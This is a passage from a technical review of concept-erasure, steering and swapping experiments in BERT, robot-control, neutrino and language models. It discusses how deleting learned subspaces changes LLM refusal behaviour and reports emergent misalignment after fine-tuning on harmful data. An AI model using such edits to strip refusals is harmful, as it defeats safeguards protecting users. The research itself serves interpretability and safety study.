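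The original experiment could not separate the effect of erasing dependency labels from the effect of the edit's size, and the evidence for dependency labels now comes from mean projection and LEACE. Erasing named entities had an effect of nearly 11 points, well above the 1.4 points for its random control, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not test it with smaller edits. The claim that part of speech matters most at layer 11 still stands for unmasked text. For masked words, Elazar and colleagues instead found large effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, and the layer-by-layer test in *LEACE* did not cover masked words.

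The conclusion that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries is now much weaker. The result shows only that deleting 22 to 36 directions from the last layer made no difference to the prediction of visible words. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers, or the head may have recovered them from what was left.

Elazar and colleagues also concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how important a concept is to the network. They found almost no correlation between the two across their six concepts. But with six data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the number of deleted directions differed greatly between concepts. The conclusion still holds, because a linear head can ignore a direction that a probe reads easily. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents amnesic probing as a way to go beyond probes,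 with the warning that erasure may leave some of the concept behind or affect other concepts.

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, a rather old model, and its variants. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of transformers' syntactic knowledge, and 58% of the results came from these models. Only 19% of the studies used any interventions.

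Incomplete erasure is still easy to miss in newer models. In experiments with eleven languages, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed from several recent models ten directions associated with a text's language. For three of the models, a probe trained before the edit fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy, while removing ten random directions left it at 100%. A probe trained after the edit still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Removing ten directions is in principle enough to equalise the averages of eleven classes, so the procedure probably found directions that the old probe relied on but missed the ones that separate the languages.

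## Measuring effects on actions, predictions and separate heads

The BERT experiments recorded how an edit changed word probabilities. Several 2026 studies edit the internal vectors of networks that choose actions, estimate physical quantities or write whole answers. The size of the effect they find depends on the concept, how much of the network runs after the edit, and which head receives the result.

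### How much of the network runs after the edit

The simplest design is to edit the last vector before the output. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on strings that interleave several kinds of brackets, to predict at each position which brackets may come next. An opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same kind is still open. The concept was stack depth, the number of open brackets of one kind. Singh trained a linear probe to predict it and took the main direction of the probe's weight matrix (its top singular vector). Singh then deleted the component along that direction from the 64-number vector at every position and passed the edited vectors straight to the decoder, a linear layer that outputs the prediction.

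With six kinds of brackets, this deletion lowered the share of correct positions and reduced the share of completely correct strings to almost zero. Deleting random directions changed neither share. Even a small error rate per position can make most strings wrong. If 95% of positions are correct and the errors are independent, only about 8% of 50-position strings are completely correct.

The experiment shows that the decoder's output depends on the deleted direction. This is unsurprising, because the correct answer depends on whether the depth is zero, and a linear decoder can give that answer only if its weights have a nonzero component along the directions that separate zero from other depths. Singh also infers from the sharp collapse that the network has no alternative encoding that could compensate. The design is a poor test of this because a decoder with fixed weights can't switch to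 another copy of the information, even if one exists.

The alternative is to edit a vector in the middle of the trunk and recompute every later layer. This tests whether the rest of the network can produce the same output without the concept at that point. The later layers may rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces or from other positions, which makes the effect smaller than in a decoder-only test. They may also amplify a small disturbance, which makes the effect larger. Singh proposes such an experiment as the next step.

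When later layers do run, the result can depend on which layer is edited. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One of them, π0.5, has a vision-language part and an "action expert" that generates the movements. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added one direction at the instruction's positions in a single layer of the vision-language part. This direction was the average difference between the vectors for the true instruction and those for the filler.

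At layer 2, this edit made the robot complete the missing instruction's task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with no edit and 6 with a random direction of the same length. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, probably because the network had already passed the instruction on to other positions and to the action expert. A linear classifier identified the goal most accurately at layer 13 (76.4%, compared with 56.4% at layer 0), so choosing the layer by classifier accuracy would have meant picking one where the edit failed.

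### Opposite results for two heads

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) edited one vector and measured the effects of each edit on two heads. Their network, PolarBERT, processes light signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Its trunk summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. A direction head estimates where the particle came from, and an uncertainty head, trained later on the frozen trunk, estimates how far off that direction is. The vector is each head's only input, so information can't bypass an edit to it.

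The researchers edited the vectors with a sparse autoencoder rather than a projection. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, here about 16 out of 1,024. Each direction has a coefficient, called a latent, which is zero for most events. To remove a latent, they set its coefficient to zero and rebuilt the vector from the others. This removes only that latent's contribution, in the events where it is active, whereas a projection would delete everything along the direction in every event.

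One latent, which the researchers call bright-clean, is active mainly for bright events with little noise. Others respond to clean events in general, or to auxiliary signals, which are more likely to be noise. The direction head's column below gives the average change in its true error. The uncertainty head predicts ln(1 + error in degrees), and its column gives the average change in this prediction.

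| Latents removed | Direction head | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Bright-clean latent and a second clean one | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 latents that favour clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 latents that favour auxiliary signals | −0.01° | −0.085 |
| Whole vector replaced by its mean (average size of change in output) | 56° | 0.85 |

A shift of 0.31 multiplies 1 + error by 1.36, so a predicted error of 9° becomes 12.6°. The increase makes sense, since an event that no longer looks bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct. Removing the bright-clean latent affected the direction head about as much as removing unrelated latents that are active equally often (0.02°).

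The uncertainty head's response also makes the direction head's null result more informative, because it shows that the edits removed something a head can use. The last row shows that the direction head does respond to large changes in its input. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that whether a concept is "represented but not used" depends on the head as well as the concept. For the bright-clean latent, the same result held in all four autoencoders they trained, and for the larger clean family it held in three. In the fourth, that family included a latent the direction head needed, and removing it changed the output by about 10°.

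This doesn't show that the direction head ignores brightness completely. A linear probe can predict an event's total light from the unedited vector with an R² of 0.96, and the bright-clean latent is active in only about 14% of events, so removing it must have left some information about brightness. Measuring how much remained after the larger removals would require a new probe.

Another latent, active in most events and larger on average for brighter ones, did affect the direction head. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0° for bright clean events and 10.9° for dim ones. But increasing it also raised the error, which was lowest at the latent's natural value. The head therefore depends on the latent staying in its usual range, much like the constant offset that makes zeroing riskier than mean replacement. It doesn't use a larger value as a sign of greater brightness. The uncertainty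 head's prediction, by contrast, changed steadily in one direction as the researchers scaled the latent up. Testing only the value zero would have shown a large effect on both heads but not this difference.

### When the output is an action

Grant and colleagues also ran an erasure experiment on π0.5. They trained a linear probe for each component of the arm's movement, and the probes predicted the movement from the network's vectors with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. Projecting out the probes' directions lowered R² to about zero, and the robot then failed at its tasks. The researchers conclude that the network relies on the information in these directions.

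The evidence for this is thin. R² fell "by construction", as they put it, because the deleted directions were the probes' own. A new probe trained after the deletion might still have succeeded. Their account gives no success rates and no comparison with deleting random directions. The probes also predicted the network's own output. Directions that predict a movement this well are likely to include those the network uses to produce it, so deleting them is close to deleting the output itself.

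They describe a random control only for a different experiment. They recorded π0.5's vectors while the robot performed one task, then wrote them into two late layers of the action expert during a different task. The arm followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. For the control, they wrote in random vectors of the same length. In 200 episodes, the arm's movements were closer to the recorded task's than to the current task's 45.5% of the time, which is about chance. But the random vectors still reduced the success rate at the current task from 95% to 30% in one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another.

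A robot's failure at a task after an edit is, alone, weak evidence that the edit removed something specific. Each movement changes the next camera image, so small errors can build up until the arm misses the object. OpenVLA, an older network, is even more fragile because it picks each component of a movement from 256 discrete steps. Replacing one layer's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which kept 87% to 96% of their variance and wasn't meant to remove anything, reduced success to zero at every layer except the last.

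A measure is more convincing when it tests a prediction of how the behaviour should change. In the injection experiment, the arm went to one particular wrong place. On a physical robot, it performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed, compared with 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 after random injections. In an erasure experiment that removes object speed, for example, the arm should mistime its grasp of moving objects but still pick up stationary ones. Researchers could also measure the edit's direct effect, before errors accumulate, by comparing the movements the network chooses for the same recorded images before and after the edit.

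### What a random subspace matches and what it misses

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how language models refuse requests. The requests came from five categories, including copyright violations and deception, and the model had to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY. For each category, they computed the differences between the model's vectors when the prompt told it to comply and when the prompt told it to follow safety policies, and kept the two main directions along which these differences varied. They deleted these directions at one layer, ran the later layers, and measured the change in ln P(REFUSE) − ln P(COMPLY). As controls, they tested 15 random two-dimensional subspaces per layer.

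| Model | Effect on the erased category | Average effect on the other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Averaged over the last twelve layers, the effect of the learned subspaces is 147 to 319 times the random effect. The paper reports this range inconsistently. Its appendix gives 24 to 319 times, and the ratios for individual layers of Mistral-7B run from 11 to 366.

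Ratios this large can easily arise even when a linear head puts little of its weight on the deleted direction. In d dimensions, the head's weights w and the input x typically have components of about ‖w‖/√d and ‖x‖/√d along a random direction, so deleting that direction changes the score by about ‖w‖‖x‖/d. If a learned direction contains 10% of the input's squared length but only 1% of the weights', deleting it changes the score by √0.1 × √0.01 × ‖w‖‖x‖, or about 0.032‖w‖‖x‖. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3-8B, this is about 130 times the random effect. The ratio is large mostly because both vectors have much smaller components along a random direction than along the learned one.

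The middle column of the table gives a stricter comparison than the random control. Erasing one category's subspace affected requests in the other categories 91% to 96% as much as requests in its own. This suggests that the edit mostly removed something the categories share, probably the general difference between refusing and complying, even though the random control alone suggests a highly specific effect. The subspaces also overlapped heavily, at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Llama-3-8B. Lasri and colleagues ran a similar test by applying noun erasers to verbs, but those erasers did no harm.

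Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this limit of the random control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The paper is about how fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a subspace by comparing the model's vectors for the same text under prompts that described the speaker as reckless and as cautious. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf projected the subspace out at every step of fine-tuning, none were. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%.

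Nadaf points out that the random control subspace matches the erased one in rank, layers and operation, but not in how much of the model's vectors it accounts for. This leaves open whether removing another, equally active subspace during training would have had the same effect. The experiment also used only one random draw, so the reported uncertainty covers variation between questions but not between subspaces. This is probably the smaller problem, because the vectors have 5,120 coordinates and nearly any random subspace of low rank would remove almost nothing from them. The model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was being trained to give, which is a sign of wider damage, though Nadaf notes that this could simply be part of the same disposition.

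A better control matches the size of the edit as well as its rank. For an orthogonal projection with mean replacement, the mean squared change is the variance the edit removes,

tr(UᵀΣU),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A researcher can compute this for the concept's subspace, then draw many random subspaces and keep those that remove about the same variance. Uniformly random directions will almost never qualify if the concept's subspace has high variance. One way to get better candidates is to shuffle the concept labels and fit mean projection to them, because the averages of two random groups tend to differ most along the directions in which the vectors vary most. For LEACE and other oblique erasers, the quantity to match is the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors, since the rank and the deleted subspace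 don't determine it. If the edit sets components to zero, the control should match the squared length removed, including the mean.

The number of random subspaces drawn limits how strong the evidence can be. If the concept's subspace has a larger effect than all B matched random subspaces, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.048 for twenty and 0.01 for 99. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used twenty control edits for each intervention, matched by how often the latents are active. Matching by activity is closer to a usage-matched control than matching rank alone, but two latents that are active equally often can still differ in size and in how much the head depends on them.

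If a control subspace is chosen because removing it changes the head's output as much as erasing the concept does, comparing the two effects is uninformative. The control has to be matched on something measured separately, such as the variance removed or the effect on a different task. A subspace matched on variance may still contain only information that no head needs, so a useful second control is the subspace of another concept that the network is known to use, preferably one uncorrelated with the first.

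### Erasing, steering and swapping

An edit can also move the concept's component instead of deleting it. Steering adds the same amount along a direction u to every input, x′ = x + αu. Swapping replaces the component inside a subspace with that of another input y:

x′ = x + UUᵀ(y − x).

This is the formula for mean replacement with y in place of the mean. In the earlier example, x = (3, 4, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and mean replacement gave (1.2, 1.6, 2). Swapping with an input whose extent along u is 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 2). Steering with α = −4 gives the same vector here, but it would change an extent of 1 to −3, which may be outside the range the network has received.

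Erasure tests whether the output needs the information, while steering tests whether moving along a direction influences the output. These tests can give different results. For example, if every input has an extent of 2 along u, replacing that extent with its mean changes nothing, but steering still changes the score of any linear head whose weights have a nonzero extent along u. Swapping between inputs with different labels tests whether the subspace contains enough of the concept to change the output from one answer to the other.

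In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used all three edits to study how language models represent whether an answer is correct. Their main data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A linear probe told correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in eleven models.

The steering experiment added the probe's direction at one layer while Qwen2-7B answered 617 questions. The model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push one way and 52% with the strongest push the other way, a total difference of 9.1 points before rounding. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points. The probe's direction therefore influences the answers, but testing only one direction doesn't establish how many others do.

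Cho and colleagues used RLACE to erase the subspace, which reduced a probe's AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested. They describe the subspace as necessary for detecting correct answers. However, the AUROC measures the probe's performance, so it checks that the erasure worked but doesn't show whether the model needs the subspace to answer correctly. As they note, it also doesn't show whether the model's own mechanism uses one dimension or eight, because removing one is enough to make the probe fail in either case.

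They argue that only the swaps bound the rank. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a k-dimensional subspace such that swapping it between a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction of whether the answer is correct. They repeated the search for nine values of k from 1 to 32. GPT-2 Large scored best with one dimension, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 with three, and GPT-2 with five. In four of the five models, the score was clearly lower with 32 dimensions. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models at the layers they tested.

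This result bounds how many dimensions were enough in the experiment. Other subspaces could work equally well, and a lower score at 32 dimensions may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting a larger subspace to limited data. As in the erasure experiment, the outcome was predicted correctness, so only the steering experiment measured the answers the model wrote.

A learned swap can also produce an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Suppose the trunk's vector is (c, 0), where c is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, and the head reads only the second coordinate, so it can't be using the concept. Swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 between an input with c = 1 and one with c = −1 still changes the head's output, because it turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). A search for any direction that flips the output could choose this one. Mean projection would delete the direction (1, 0) and correctly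 leave the head's output unchanged, so comparing the two edits would expose the problem.

### What a null effect can mean

Null effects are easier to interpret when the researcher already knows that the network uses the information. In their image-classifier experiment, Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing a cue from the picture lowered the score of the predicted class, so the classifier was known to use the cue. Swapping in cue-free states at the cue's location still had little effect in the deeper layers. By that point, the cue's influence no longer depends on the states at its original location, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in.

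An edit can therefore remove a cue from its location without ending the network's reliance on it. For each image, the researchers' correction method chooses a layer before lock-in begins, where a local edit can still undo most of the cue's effect.

In most erasure experiments, nobody knows beforehand whether the network uses the concept, so a null effect has several possible explanations. One is that the head doesn't use it. The neutrino study gives fairly good evidence that its direction head doesn't use the bright-clean latent. A second head responded strongly to the same edit, the direction head had no other input, and removing a family of related latents made no difference either. Writing typical values from one kind of event into the other also left the predicted direction unchanged.

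A null result can also mean that the erasure was incomplete. Nadaf tried to remove the persona subspace from a fine-tuned model by projecting it out of the weight matrices that write to it. The edited model became misaligned at the same injected dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it was still inside the region that the edit should have cleared. Because the edit failed, the null result is not evidence of how the model would behave without the subspace. In other experiments, a newly trained probe is used to check whether the erasure worked.

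A backup route can also hide an effect, even after a complete erasure at one site. Suppose an output is the larger of two numbers, each of which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't. When the concept is present, setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1, so testing each number separately would show no effect, but setting both to 0 changes the output. A backup is more likely to hide an effect in a full rerun than in a decoder-only test, because later layers can draw on information from other positions. Erasing the concept at several sites together, as concept scrubbing does, can expose the backup.

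When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a fine-tuned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%), although removing the subspace throughout training had prevented it completely. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes, or the edit may be weaker at that stage. Nadaf says the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Erasing the subspace during training shows what the model learns without it, and only the later edit tests what the finished model uses.

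The edit may also be in the wrong place. Grant and colleagues could identify the robot's goal well above chance from just 20 of the 1,024 coordinates in a late layer of the action expert. Replacing only those 20 with values from another task had little effect, and in three of five pairs of tasks the robot still completed its original task every time. Replacing all 1,024 reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs. Adding a single direction in layer 2 of the vision-language part was enough to supply a missing goal, so the small swap's weak effect doesn't mean that the network makes no use of its representation of the goal.

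Finally, the measurement may be too coarse to detect a real effect. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 50 attempts before an edit, a second set of 50 attempts can't reliably reveal a fall of less than about 12 percentage points. An average can also hide opposite changes, such as when an edit makes half the predictions more accurate and half less accurate. A report of a null result should therefore include the change in the overall score, its confidence interval, and the average size of the change in individual outputs.
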